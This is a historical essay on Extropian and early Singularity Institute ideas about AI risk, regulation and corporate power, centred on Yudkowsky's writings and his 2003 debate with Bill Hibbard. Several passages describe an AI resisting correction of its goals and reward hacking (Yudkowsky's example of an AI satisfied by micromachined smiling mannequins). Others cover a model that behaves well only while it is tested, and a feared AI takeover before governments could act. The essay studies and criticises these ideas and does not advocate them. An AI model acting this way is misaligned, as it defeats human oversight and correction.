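Some members of the Extropians list also published longer documents that spell out what many of their messages only imply. The most useful are Max More's statements of Extropian doctrine and three texts that Yudkowsky published between 2000 and 2004. They can be used to test a variant of the neglect reading, in which optimism about technology mattered more than dislike of the state. On this account, people who believed that technology was good and unstoppable had only one worry left, which was whether engineers would give an AI the right goals.

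### Optimism as a principle

*The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) lists seven principles, including "practical optimism" and "intelligent technology". More contrasted practical optimism with both pessimism and faith, meaning the hope that God, the state or extraterrestrials will solve our problems for us. He wanted "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but he didn't want Extropians to hold back progress or shrink from the unfamiliar. He listed AI, between electronic communications and neuroscience, among fifteen developments that he expected to change life for the better.

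The political principle in this version was Open Society. Some accounts date it to 2000, but More (1998) told the list about it on 21 October 1998, in *Extropian Principles 3.0*. Under this heading, More opposed "dangerous concentrations of coercive power". A few paragraphs earlier, he listed companies, along with clubs and private communities, as restrictive arrangements that people may join by consent and must be free to leave, which gave Extropians a reason not to apply the warning to firms.

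More proposed the proactionary principle in 2004 in response to the precautionary principle, which lets governments restrict an activity that might do serious harm before anyone has proved that it does. More objected that restrictions do harm too. If a regulator keeps a heart drug off the market for five years to look for side effects, some patients will die waiting, and the regulator should count those deaths. Under his principle, the freedom to innovate comes first, people who want a restriction should justify it, and any restriction should be in proportion to the likelihood and size of the harm. A later wording of the Extropian Principles, on the Lifeboat Foundation's site, uses "proaction" as another name for practical optimism.

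More's proactionary principle came too late to shape Yudkowsky's texts of 2000 and 2001, but it turned an attitude Extropians already had into a rule. It doesn't imply that AI is safe. Someone who thought AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone could accept it and still favor very strict limits, because the harm would be so large.

### The reply to Bill Joy

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. He argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, because small groups could use these technologies and the products might copy themselves. He proposed relinquishment, an agreement to give up research on the most dangerous technologies, and cited the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as precedents. Max More replied with an essay urging readers to embrace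 the future, not relinquish it.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book published by the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky (2001) objected above all to Joy's use of the word "we". If humanity were united enough to give up AI, he argued, it could much more easily end world hunger. He also argued that computers would keep improving even if the United States and most other countries banned AI, so it would come within reach of a country that ignored the ban, then a small group, and finally one hacker in a basement. He wanted anyone who claimed to be able to halt the growth of computing power to rid the world of nuclear weapons first, as a test.

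The example of nuclear weapons proves less than Yudkowsky thought. No government has abolished them, but treaties and pressure have kept most countries from building any, and he himself favored stopping their spread. Joy's example of biological weapons is no clearer, because the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning them and then ran a large secret program. These cases suggest that agreements can slow a technology down for decades but seldom end it, which leaves open whether slowing AI down would have done any good.

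Yudkowsky had already told den Otter that 150,000 people would die for each day of delay. At that rate, a year's delay would mean about 55 million deaths, or 0.9% of the six billion people then alive. On those figures alone, a year's delay would have been worthwhile if it had cut the chance of human extinction by more than about one percentage point.

He rejected delay because he thought it would raise the chance of extinction. As computers get faster, he argued, building an AI takes less brilliance, but working out how to make it Friendly takes as much as ever. The longer people wait, the more likely it is that someone who can build an AI but can't make it Friendly will build one. He concluded that the best time to create a Friendly AI was soon after computers became fast enough. This argument leaves out what researchers might learn about safety in the meantime, the usual reason for wanting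 a delay.

Yudkowsky's institute accepted Joy's warning but rejected his remedy. In a later paper on the institute's site, Muehlhauser and Helm cite Joy's article as one source for the claim that an AI with goals unlike ours could be disastrous.

### Why goals seemed the only thing left to change

The inference from optimism to goals goes roughly like this:

1. Advanced technology, including superhuman AI, can do enormous good.
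2. Nobody can prevent superhuman AI for long.
3. So what matters is what kind of AI comes first.
4. What an AI does depends on its goals.
5. So the job is to give it the right ones.

Step 5 doesn't follow from the first two steps, which leave open who will own the AI, how many there should be, and which technologies should come first. Yudkowsky did consider the order, because he wanted AI to arrive before nanotechnology. To conclude that goals matter more than ownership, he also had to believe that a superintelligence wouldn't become benevolent by itself and that its owner couldn't overrule it. Both are beliefs about how minds work, and a pessimist could hold them as easily as an optimist.

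Yudkowsky's history is a fairly clean test, since for some years he had the optimism without these beliefs. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he recalled thinking at sixteen that he only had to build a powerful self-improving mind and "wave it cheerily on its way". He did not admit that there was a problem until he was twenty (he turned twenty in September 1999).

Traces of the earlier view survive in *The Singularitarian Principles*, a manifesto dated 1 January 2000 and revised in April 2001. In it, Yudkowsky (2000) called on supporters to bring about the singularity as fast as possible, arguing that somebody would sooner or later build either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that only the superintelligence could have a conscience. He admitted that he had once been sure a superintelligence would be supremely ethical. He also considered what to do if everyone somehow knew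 that any superintelligence would exterminate humanity. Even then, he wrote, creating one might be a goal all of humanity could share, because dying to create something better seemed less pointless than dying of old age. At this stage, his enthusiasm for the singularity made extinction seem more bearable to him and gave him no reason to design anything.

His hopes for the technology were much the same before and after he began to work on goals, but his view of whether intelligence brings morality with it had changed. The evidence is partly his own memory of his teens, but the story is unflattering to him and the manifesto supports it.

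Other people combined the same beliefs differently:

| Person | Hopes for advanced technology | View of stopping AI research | Did they fear AI itself? | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More, 1998 to 2004 | Very high | Opposed it | Little sign of it | Keep innovating, with care |
| Yudkowsky in his teens | Very high | Opposed it | No | Build a superintelligence quickly |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | Very high | Thought it impossible | Yes | Build one with the right goals |
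| Den Otter, 2000 | High, for uploaded humans | Wanted to curb it by persuasion | Yes | Upload and improve humans first |
| Joy, 2000 | Mixed | Wanted it for the worst technologies | Yes | Give up the research |

More's row is the common Extropian position, if Hughes was right that most Extropians dismissed catastrophic risks. They shared Yudkowsky's optimism but saw no great danger, so optimism alone can't have produced his threat model. It did rule out Joy's answer of giving up the technology, so Yudkowsky, who feared AI, looked for a solution that would still let somebody build it.

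Yudkowsky used to think governments couldn't stop AI, but he now wants a treaty to stop it. He still fears misalignment, so that fear doesn't depend on his earlier view of governments.

### Where the belief that nobody could stop it came from

Politics is more likely to have influenced step 2 than the other steps. Yudkowsky called one of his Singularitarian principles "Nonsuppression". He opposed banning or even regulating nanotechnology, even though he expected it to lead inevitably to a short war across the whole planet. He traced this attitude to "transhumanist anarchocapitalism", which he said had grown out of libertarian science fiction, and wrote that people from this background feel very strongly about attempts to suppress technology.

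He then wrote that "an intellectual heritage isn't an argument" and gave four reasons for the principle:

- Everyone who wants to ban one technology will meet someone who wants to ban theirs, so futurists who try to suppress each other's work will all lose.
- A ban in Western democracies would leave the technology to rogue states and terrorists.
- Fear spreads, and a law against nanotechnology would prepare the way for a law against AI.
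- Nobody can know enough to steer the future this way. Nanotechnology might turn out to be necessary for building the computers that AI needs.

Only the third reason requires any dislike of regulation, and a socialist would give the others some weight. Still, someone without a libertarian background who expected a technology to start a world war would probably have looked harder at the case for regulating it, so that background may well have made weak arguments seem sufficient.

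The manifesto is less libertarian on other subjects. Yudkowsky thought the selfish ethics of some transhumanists was part of an overreaction to the disaster of communism. He also used libertarianism as a model for sharing the benefits of AI. He argued that a libertarian must want liberty for everyone, and that a person who wants it only for himself might as well support a dictatorship. Likewise, he thought a true supporter of the singularity must want it for the whole human race.

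### How to give an AI a goal it can correct

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky distinguished an AI's supergoal, which it pursues for its own sake, from its subgoals, which it pursues only because they lead to the supergoal. He saw two ways that simply writing down a description of the supergoal could fail. The AI might change the description if that is easier than satisfying it, like a student who breaks into the school's computer to change a grade. If the programmers prevent this by making the AI protect the description, it will also resist when they try to correct a mistake in it.

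His solution was to have the AI treat Friendliness as something in the outside world that it knows imperfectly. What the programmers tell it is then evidence about Friendliness, not a definition of it. If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's current description of Friendliness, and that description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. The AI's doubt about its description gives it a reason to keep listening to the programmers, since ignoring them would make it less likely to discover its mistakes.

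The AI must also learn that the programmers make mistakes. If a programmer types "You have been Fierndly" and then corrects it, the AI can work out that people don't always type what they mean. It can then examine why the programmers hold their moral views, discard whatever comes from prejudice or error, and finally revise its own code into what the programmers should have written.

Yudkowsky wanted to base the AI's morality only on what nearly all human beings have in common. If the AI combined everyone's wishes, he argued, selfish wishes would mostly cancel out because each favors a different person, while wishes for the good of all would reinforce each other. This argument works better for individuals than for groups, because a billion people who want their shared religion to rule the world don't cancel each other out.

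The book also addresses the worry that only the rich would benefit. Yudkowsky replied that this would require a slow singularity, because a superintelligent Friendly AI wouldn't care "how many green pieces of paper you own". He expected it to offer each of the six billion people alive an equal share of the solar system. His reply rested on a belief about speed, rather than on the politics that critics blame. By his own reasoning, the worry would have been serious if the transition were slow, and giving everyone an equal share conflicts with libertarian ideas of how people come to own things.

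He did imagine a slower world in a footnote, where an AI working for the advertising company DoubleClick refuses to target banner ads for cigarette makers. Even in this example the company's behavior improves because someone has given the AI a conscience, and the company's owners and the law stay as they were. (He did not want Congress to write his theory into law.)

### What humanity would want on reflection

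In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed a new answer to what an AI's goals should be, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. He explained volition with an example in which a man named Fred must choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Although Fred decides on box A, his volition in Yudkowsky's sense is box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts.

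An AI could apply the same idea to harder cases by predicting what Fred would want if he also thought faster and were more like the person he wishes to be. Suppose Fred intends to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI examines Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve, that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he would be horrified at himself if the hatred faded. In that case, Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

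The AI would make such predictions for everyone alive, including how people would influence each other as they grew wiser together, and act only where the results agreed. Yudkowsky wanted it to consider how firm and clear a wish was as well as how many people shared it, so a firm wish shared by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one shared by 60%. He also thought it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If humanity's wishes proved too chaotic to predict, the AI should ask a programmer or shut itself down.

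He intended this process to govern the world only temporarily. Its first task would be to determine what humanity would like in its place, which might be a different AI, a constitution or no AI at all. Two days after finishing the essay, he decided that his rules about agreement mostly belonged to a later stage, but he left them in with a note that the text was already obsolete.

Tarleton's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010) presented the idea as an alternative to programming one moral theory into a machine. On a LessWrong page last updated in 2023, Yudkowsky recommends it only to people who are extremely confident they can align an AI with complicated goals. He wrote in 2004 that choosing something nice for the AI to do was not the hard part. He thought a designer's wishes would have no effect on the outcome without a technical solution.

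### Guarding against the programmers

The essay lists seven aims for the design, and three of them are about capture by the programmers or anyone else.

Yudkowsky wanted to avoid "hijacking the destiny of humankind". He called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserve no larger vote than anyone else. He imagined a man named Dennis who thinks it would be fair for Dennis to own the world. Since other people might also give advice that favors themselves, Yudkowsky promised to delete the adviser's name from any advice before reading it. "Give me the world" then becomes "give somebody the world", which nobody has a reason to recommend.

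Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI. If every careful team would start its AI from the wishes of all humanity, no team would gain by finishing first. He tested this idea on an imagined team of al-Qaeda programmers who are clever enough to succeed and afraid of making a mistake. They ask what they would advise an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. He would ignore advice to obey the Qur'an, so the only advice that would work is to consult everybody's considered wishes. Yudkowsky concludes that the programmers should follow that advice themselves.

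The system was meant to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny. As people became wiser, their actual decisions would come closer to their volitions, and the system would gradually turn into direct voting.

Yudkowsky therefore knew that whoever builds a superintelligence might use it to rule, and he made preventing this a central aim of the design, which is more than we would expect from the neglect reading. But these safeguards depend on programmers choosing to adopt them, and the essay has no plan for those who don't. Before asking whether rival teams would have anything to fight over, Yudkowsky tells the reader to suppose that "we filter out all the AI projects run by Dennises", without saying who would do the filtering.

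Yudkowsky left this gap because he thought a Dennis would probably fail. He wrote that people careless enough to choose foolish goals for an AI would mostly be careless enough to get the engineering wrong too, and would kill everyone instead of ruling them. He worried less about terrorists than about well-meaning university researchers with venture capital, because both would cause the same disaster and academic and corporate researchers were far more likely to get there first. Companies therefore appear in his threat model as groups that might destroy the world by accident, which is almost exactly what the technical reading predicts. A critic can fairly add that this conclusion depends on control being very hard, and that Yudkowsky had no second plan in case a company turned out to be able to control its AI.

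Yudkowsky also discussed the libertarian objection that the AI should carry out each person's own volition and never impose a collective one. He answered that humanity could move from a collective system to an individual one but couldn't easily go back. He added that an individual system would have to follow the wishes of infants, who might not want to grow into human adults. He conceded that he might one day discover that his own philosophy led to pure libertarianism and that he had thrown away the chance to free humanity, but he wrote that this would be "better than being dead". Libertarianism may have influenced his view of regulation, but it did not determine what he wanted a superintelligence to do.

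### Was the talk of safety a strategy?

Gleiberman (2023) offers a less charitable explanation in *Effective Altruism*, a University of Antwerp working paper, arguing that effective altruism is a Trojan horse for transhumanism. By the late 1990s, she writes, the Extropians' libertarianism and boundless optimism had become an embarrassment to transhumanists who wanted academics and officials to take them seriously. In 2002 Hughes advised the movement to emphasize safety and fairness. Bostrom and others then reversed the old optimism, warning of extinction while still promoting the technologies that might cause it. Gleiberman calls this inoculation, because admitting a project's faults in advance protects it from attack.

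The dates don't support this for Yudkowsky. He was arguing on the Extropians list in March 2000 that a superintelligence might wipe everyone out. *Creating Friendly AI*, from June 2001, describes AI as an existential risk and reports that Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven sudden ways humanity could die out. Both came before Hughes's paper, and Hughes, by his own account, hadn't studied the Singularity Institute's work. Yudkowsky was also warning fellow enthusiasts, many of whom disliked his remedy, so he seems unlikely to have been trying to improve transhumanism's image with outsiders.

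Gleiberman's account fits Bostrom and the World Transhumanist Association better. The association wanted academic respectability and warned of extinction from the start. This could have been a strategy, but its members could equally have been sincerely worried and wanted serious colleagues. *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat*, an essay on transhumanist ideas of the future, distinguishes libertarian, liberal and conservative versions, which suggests several currents with different attitudes to risk rather than one movement changing its message.

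Nor is it clear that anyone replaced the optimism with pessimism. Gleiberman herself quotes the Singularity Institute telling donors in 2002 that no other investment would do as much good as the singularity, a year after it published a long book on how the same event could go wrong. Bostrom's 2003 paper on "astronomical waste", which she treats as the movement's guiding text, also combines hope and fear. He calculated that settling our region of the universe one second sooner would allow more than 10²⁹ additional human lives. Delay would therefore lose many lives, but extinction would lose all of them, so he concluded that someone who wants to maximize the number of good lives should put reducing the risk of extinction far ahead of speed. His caution follows from his optimism, because extinction is a greater loss if the future is expected to be good.

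In her criticism of step 2, she argues that writers who say superintelligence will arrive unless some catastrophe prevents it overlook the possibility that a society might decide not to build it. This criticism doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Bostrom said in 2015 that it would be a huge tragedy if machine intelligence were never developed, and someone who feels that way has little reason to look hard for a way to stop it.

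## The 2003 exchange between Bill Hibbard and Eliezer Yudkowsky over corporate power

Yudkowsky seldom had to explain in his own essays why he didn't fear rule by companies, but in May 2003 Bill Hibbard pressed him on it. Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the author of a book on superintelligent machines, posted a critique of the Singularity Institute's guidelines on Friendly AI to the SL4 mailing list and to a list about general AI. The argument lasted three weeks.

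A passage in *Creating Friendly AI* had provoked Hibbard (section 4.2.1 in the version he read). Yudkowsky wrote there that if anyone got Congress to regulate AI, he "would expect the final set of regulations adopted to be completely unworkable". He saw less need for a law because "the most advanced projects will have the brightest AI researchers", whom he considered most likely to solve the problem.

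Yudkowsky gave other reasons that Hibbard didn't quote. He wrote that everyone who proposed rules for AI seemed to want something unbreakable, like the laws that forbid Isaac Asimov's fictional robots to harm people, and that a legislator with that attitude would treat an AI's ability to correct its own goals as a loophole. He also argued that a court couldn't tell whether a project had obeyed. He compared such a law to one that required programmers to write modular code, meaning code in separate parts. People who didn't understand the idea would write code that only looked modular. He also objected on principle, writing that "I have a bright idea, so give me power over others" stops working as soon as a second person says it.

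### Who sets the values

Hibbard (2003), in *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, agreed that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas and that many of them would mean well. But he expected wealthy organizations to obtain the ideas, because researchers would publish or sell them or work for hire, or because governments would seize them, as he said had happened to cryptography research in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would then run on those organizations' $5 billion computers, not on a researcher's $5,000 desktop.

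Hibbard expected an AI's owners to choose what it learned to value, which would be profits for a company and political or military power for a government. He thought the most dangerous AIs would be those able to form close personal relations with huge numbers of people. He believed that only a strong public movement, working through elected government, could force the owners to serve everyone else. He wanted an agency to monitor AI projects, and compared its rules to those that already covered dangerous cars, household chemicals and pollution.

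Hibbard's other complaint about power was that the guidelines used terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. A car company could therefore decide that a "good" change to its AI's goals was one that sold more cars. The full definition of Friendliness required an AI that already understood most of humanity. Until an AI reached that point, programmers working for an employer would decide what it learned. On 16 May, Hibbard told another list member that the institute was so afraid of defining the goal wrongly that it had left the goal vague, and that this helped "the main danger for safe AI, namely powerful people and institutions".

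Hibbard thought misalignment was a real danger, but he ranked the dangers of AI differently than Yudkowsky did. His example of misalignment was HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, which values its own life above the lives of the crew.

### "There is nothing to fight over"

Yudkowsky replied shortly after midnight the next day. Few people want to destroy the world on purpose, he wrote, and the problem is that someone may do it by accident. His argument went like this:

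1. A good AI must be able to improve morally, as people and civilizations do. Fixing one group's present values in it forever would be unfair and deadly, whoever the group was.
2. Anyone who knows how to give an AI any set of values also knows how to give it values that represent the whole species.
3. If the builders commit to doing that, nobody gains by controlling the project.
4. Someone who thinks AIs simply do as they are told will never rule the world. That person either fails to build a powerful AI or, with enough computing power, builds one without understanding it, and it destroys everyone.

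Yudkowsky argued that people who quarrel about the AI's values are "fighting over who gets to commit suicide". He agreed with Hibbard that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but his reason was that they would let careless people succeed at building AI.

The argument is weakest between steps 2 and 3. Someone who can give an AI any values can give it selfish ones, and knowing how to be fair doesn't give them a reason to be fair. Yudkowsky relied here on a belief about character, saying he could hardly imagine that anyone able to master the art "would use it to do something so small and mean". This fits badly with what he had told den Otter in 2000, that humans evolved to be corruptible. It also doesn't account for employers, who may control how experts' work is used. The physicists who built the atomic bomb understood it better than anyone, but the US government decided what to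 do with it.

### The six assumptions

Yudkowsky then listed six things he thought Hibbard must believe, and rejected them all because he had "a different model of AI". In plain words:

1. *AIs are tools.* Like any other technology, they help their users get what they want in the short term.
2. *Power follows hardware.* Everyone knows much the same methods, so whoever has the most computers has the most powerful AI.
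3. *AI arrives gradually.* No AI rewrites itself into a superintelligence in a short time (a "hard takeoff"), so it doesn't matter who is first.
4. *Giving an AI values is easy.* Anyone can specify any values, and the AI will reliably follow them.
5. *Inspectors can check the values.* A government employee can examine a design and tell whether it is safe.
6. *There is something to vote on.* Officials can understand the choices that matter, the public and the owners want different ones, and the public gains more by getting its way than it loses by overruling people who know more about AI.

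Suppose a company's AI steers customers toward the company's own products, and a law stops this. The customers benefit. But if the law is clumsy and adds a one-in-a-thousand chance that an AI kills everyone, that amounts to about six million expected deaths at the 2003 world population. Yudkowsky expected the harm from this kind of added risk to far outweigh the benefit to customers.

Yudkowsky said he might "write it off as ordinary politics" if officials really could understand the choices and the public disputed them. He also said that programs with major social effects that belonged to powerful organizations, but couldn't rapidly improve themselves, were "not the kind of AI I worry about".

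This exchange is some of the best available evidence on the three readings. Hibbard had described the corporate threat to Yudkowsky, who set it aside because of a belief about how AI would develop, much as the technical reading would lead us to expect. But Yudkowsky said that such programs weren't his subject, not that they would be harmless, and a socialist with the same technical beliefs might have found it harder to leave them to others.

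Hibbard answered on 11 May that he didn't hold several of these beliefs. He had never said that AIs served only short-term goals or that safe AI was easy to build, and his book discussed how AIs would evolve. He did think that important algorithms never stayed secret from powerful organizations for long. He pointed out that governments already inspect the designs of nuclear plants. He replied to the sixth point that AIs built to maximize profits "may end up empowering their owners at everyone else's expense".

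Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the lists, thought the disagreement was mostly about speed. Hibbard replied on 26 May that intelligence would rise very fast, but only years or decades after the first intelligent machines, which might be decades away. That would leave time for the public to become alarmed and for politicians to act. He also thought regulating the experiments of 2003 would be counterproductive, so neither he nor Yudkowsky wanted a law at the time.

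### A draft law

Yudkowsky routinely challenged people who wanted regulation to name one enforceable rule that would improve the odds. Hibbard tried on 29 May, proposing that any machine that learns and can do at least 10¹⁵ operations a second be required to start with human happiness as its only reward. Experts on human behavior would train a separate program to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language. The threshold was a guess, about 25 times the speed of the large computing center he gave as an example of where AI would first appear.

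In the strict version, only a government project modeled on the Manhattan Project could build such machines, with exemptions for harmless uses. Powerful chips would detect when someone had joined them into a large cluster and stop working without an inspection certificate. Police would recruit informers among the few experts any illegal project would need, and treaties would provide for international inspectors. A milder version would license private projects, place inspectors in their design teams and make the designers prove they had complied. Hibbard opposed an industry plan for enforcing copyright and admitted that the chip lock resembled it.

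Hibbard's ideas on enforcement have held up better than his numbers. Few factories can make advanced chips, and a big AI project is still hard to hide. But a single Nvidia data-center chip now exceeds 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low precision that AI uses, and phones exceed the 10¹² that he thought would be plenty for a chip in ordinary use.

The most serious problem was the reward itself. Less than two hours later, in a message Hibbard quoted, Yudkowsky objected that an AI rewarded for smiles "gets satisfied by quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". It would behave well as long as real people were its easiest source of smiles, and then replace them. Hibbard answered that an intelligent machine would learn that happiness depends on family, food, freedom and friends. He wrote that he loved the happiness in his wife's voice and had never thought of replacing her with a doll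 and a tape recording.

Yudkowsky had the better argument. Hibbard cares about his wife, but the machine would care about whatever triggered its reward, and it could know that a doll isn't happy and still prefer dolls. Yudkowsky made the point again in 2006, writing that a superintelligence doesn't look over its code and hand it back if the result isn't what the programmers meant, because "the AI *is* the code". He also thought that Hibbard saw safe AI as a fairly easy theoretical problem and the main issue as political. Hibbard had denied in 2003 that he thought the theoretical problem was easy, but his draft law would have worked only if it was.

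If Yudkowsky was right, the law would have required every large project in the country to build the same fatal machine, which is the mistake he had expected Congress to make. But Hibbard wasn't a legislator, and he had said that professionals would need to refine his ideas. The inspections and chip controls could also have enforced a better rule.

### Congress and the public

By then the argument had turned to whom to trust. Samantha Atkins, who had opposed an AI ruler in 2000, wrote that most Americans believed in demons, couldn't find Iraq on a map, and didn't deserve Hibbard's faith in them. Yudkowsky wrote that "there is no divine right of democracy" and that Congress "is not capable of understanding how little it knows". Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said people would have to choose between their elected representatives and the Singularity Institute. On the web page with his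 critique, he accused the institute of contempt for the democratic process and said it reminded him of arguing with Marxists in the 1960s and 1970s.

Atkins's message can fairly be called contemptuous, and Yudkowsky's came close. The contempt wasn't especially libertarian. Libertarians usually object that legislators coerce people or serve themselves, while Yudkowsky objected that they were ignorant. Hayek similarly complained that planners were ignorant, but a follower of Hayek would have said the same of the institute.

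### Technical reasons and political ones

Yudkowsky's case against worrying about corporate rule rested mostly on technical claims about how fast AI might improve and how hard it would be to control. The one non-technical part was his confidence that people able to control an AI would be too decent to abuse it.

Yudkowsky's case against regulation combined a technical argument with political ones. The technical argument was that inspectors can't verify that a design is safe from its visible features. The political arguments were that politics would slow the free exchange of ideas, that Congress doesn't know its limits, and that clever people shouldn't demand power over others. The last of these is the closest to libertarianism.

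The two cases also conflict, because if careless companies might kill everyone, there is an obvious reason to want someone to stop them. In 2006 Hibbard, in *the Singularity Summit and regulation of AI*, suspected that the institute meant to build a friendly AI first and have it take over before governments could react. The same day he submitted *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* to the summit's organizers, asking how anyone would enforce the institute's design without a government if the institute was not planning such a takeover. Yudkowsky's 2001 book had relied on persuasion and on building the institute's own AI.

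### If Yudkowsky was wrong

One way to find out which of Yudkowsky's six assumptions mattered is to suppose each was wrong in turn and see what he would have had to give up.

| If this is true | He must give up | He can keep |
|---|---|---|
| AIs are obedient tools | The claim that there is nothing to fight over | His doubts about Congress |
| Power follows hardware | His trust that the brightest researchers will lead | His fear of accidents, now mostly at rich organizations |
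| AI arrives gradually | His reason for leaving company-owned AI to ordinary politics | His view that giving an AI good goals is hard |
| Giving an AI values is easy | Misalignment as the main danger, and the claim that there is nothing to fight over | His doubts about Congress |
| Inspectors can check the values | His main technical objection to regulation | His fear of misalignment, which would now favor regulation |
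| There is something to vote on | The claim that there is nothing to fight over | His fear of misalignment, if owners control only part of what an AI does |

His fear of misalignment still makes sense under most of these changes, but his indifference to who owns the AI is much easier to undermine. That indifference depends above all on the fourth assumption. The hard takeoff he stressed makes ownership unimportant only if the owner can't control the result. If an AI could become superintelligent in a week and its makers could give it any goals they liked, the first company to build one would rule the world.

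Yudkowsky had already partly addressed the second assumption. In 2001 he wrote that if funding turned out to matter more than brilliance, safety would depend on how widely the AI community accepted a workable theory of Friendliness. This is sensible, but it doesn't cover the case of a rich company that knows the theory and doesn't want to use it.

### The assumptions in 2025 and 2026

Hibbard's forecast of a $5 billion computer was a good one. A few companies train the strongest models in data centers that cost billions of dollars, and competitors who learn the same methods follow some months behind. As Hibbard expected, AI has improved through a long series of models rather than in one leap. It also does a growing share of the research on its successors, so a much faster phase may still come, which Hibbard also expected.

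Yudkowsky was right that setting an AI's values isn't easy, but it has proved far from impossible. Models mostly behave as their makers want, though they sometimes cheat or deceive. Rewards based on human approval have also caused a mild form of the mannequin problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users, and said the company had given too much weight to their short-term feedback. Anthropic wrote a constitution for its Claude models, which confirms Hibbard's prediction about who would choose the values. He did not predict its content, which warns against a takeover by Anthropic's own staff, although a company's published principles needn't be all that it trains for.

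Yudkowsky's doubts about inspectors have held up fairly well. Nobody can reliably read a model's values from the billions of numbers inside it, so government testers mostly watch how it behaves, and a model that behaves well only for now could pass. His view of Congress has held up less well. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, Bourgon (2023) describes telling a Senate forum, on behalf of the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, why it should fear a loss of control over AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, reports a House hearing on competition with China at which one member played a clip from *The Matrix* to warn of AI beyond human control, and another asked about strategic surprise from automated research. These legislators may still write bad laws, but they had some idea of what they didn't know.

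Voters also have plenty to decide. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots, and some form close attachments to them, as Hibbard feared. Officials can understand the question of how a company should be allowed to use that influence. By Yudkowsky's own standard this is ordinary politics, and it has gone on for years without the takeoff that was supposed to make it unimportant.

### How far a single exchange can go

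Yudkowsky wrote his reply within a day, in a public argument with Hibbard. In 2006 he told Hibbard that people don't expect an email they wrote in thirty minutes to meet the standards of a journal article. He was also only one of the founders, and Bostrom or Sandberg might have answered quite differently.

The critique was also a poor test of Yudkowsky's view of corporate power, because Hibbard raised that worry and demanded regulation in the same message. Yudkowsky might have objected more to the regulation than to the worry, as solution aversion predicts. A cleaner test would have paired the same worry with a remedy that needed no government, such as publishing the code of every powerful AI.

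Yudkowsky's dislike of regulating technology was older than this exchange and, by his own account, had libertarian roots, so some of his technical arguments may have come later, without his realizing it, to defend it. A reader's comment under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, his later essay on his early mistakes, refers to his realization in "late 2002" that building a Friendly AI was harder and more dangerous than he had thought. Six months afterwards he was as hostile to regulation as ever. That is consistent with an old political habit, though he could have replied that the harder the problem was, the less use Congress would be. He did not come to support treaties until many years later.

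Hibbard also had political views. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, his 2005 paper, argues that society should raise everyone to basic happiness before adding to the wealth of the rich. He expected AI to come slowly and simple values to work, which suited his wish for regulators to have a role. Some of his technical views changed. His web page, *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, lists a 2012 paper on stopping an AI from fooling itself about its own success, and a note from the same year titled "The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column". That December he won the Singularity Institute's prize for a paper on AI safety and became a research associate there. In 2016 he wrote that he had long thought the social and political dangers of AI more serious than the technical ones.

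## Political remedies compared, from world government to markets

Hibbard and Yudkowsky disagreed about both technology and politics, so their exchange can't show how much each disagreement contributed. It helps to compare several other thinkers who went to the same meetings and read the same books as Yudkowsky but wanted very different political remedies, from a world government to a market with no state.

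Many of these thinkers knew each other. Bostrom's first long paper on human extinction grew out of a talk to members of Drexler's Foresight Institute, as he explained in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*. In the finished paper, he thanked Hanson, Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute, and Bill Joy.

### More and Bostrom on the state

Bell and Taillandier, in *Cosmos-Politanism*, trace what transhumanists have wanted for the world as a whole since the First World War. (Duncan Bell is a political theorist at Cambridge, not the Tom W. Bell who co-founded *Extropy*.) The paper begins in the 1920s with the British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and crystallographer J. D. Bernal. Both were socialists who looked to the Soviet Union as a model and thought people would have to abolish capitalism before they could remake humanity. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism" in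 the 1950s, was a liberal and the first head of UNESCO. All three had high hopes for technology without being libertarian, and libertarians joined the movement only later.

Bell and Taillandier contrast More with Bostrom in the years after the Cold War. More rejected every formal political organization, including libertarian parties, and called Extropianism a politics of individual behavior. They read him as also believing that economic success reflected moral superiority and that concern for equality never justified interfering with anyone's rights. He expected states to keep governing the Earth and hoped for something better in space.

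Bostrom thought a free market might not preserve things people value but can't sell, such as leisure and play. He wanted governments to subsidize beneficial human enhancements, outlaw harmful ones, and coordinate with each other against threats to human survival.

Bell and Taillandier also find that nearly all socialist and liberal transhumanists gave the leading role to a small group of scientists, entrepreneurs or experts, or to advanced computers. That habit could explain some of what critics blame on libertarianism. A person who expects a gifted few to guide humanity may not ask what happens if the few serve their own interests. Yudkowsky, for example, was confident that nobody able to control an AI would use it for something small and mean. But the habit didn't affect everyone in the same way, because Bostrom did ask what would happen if the few acted selfishly.

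### Bostrom's list of 2002

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. The second half of the definition can include political disasters that kill nobody. He sorted the risks into four groups.

| Group | What happens | An example in which people or competition do the damage |
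|---|---|---|
| Bang | Sudden extinction | A tyrant or terrorist releases an engineered virus |
| Crunch | Human life goes on but never develops much further | A religious or ecological movement rules the world and stops progress |
| Shriek | People become posthuman, but in a very narrow way | A small group controls the first superintelligence and chooses its goals |
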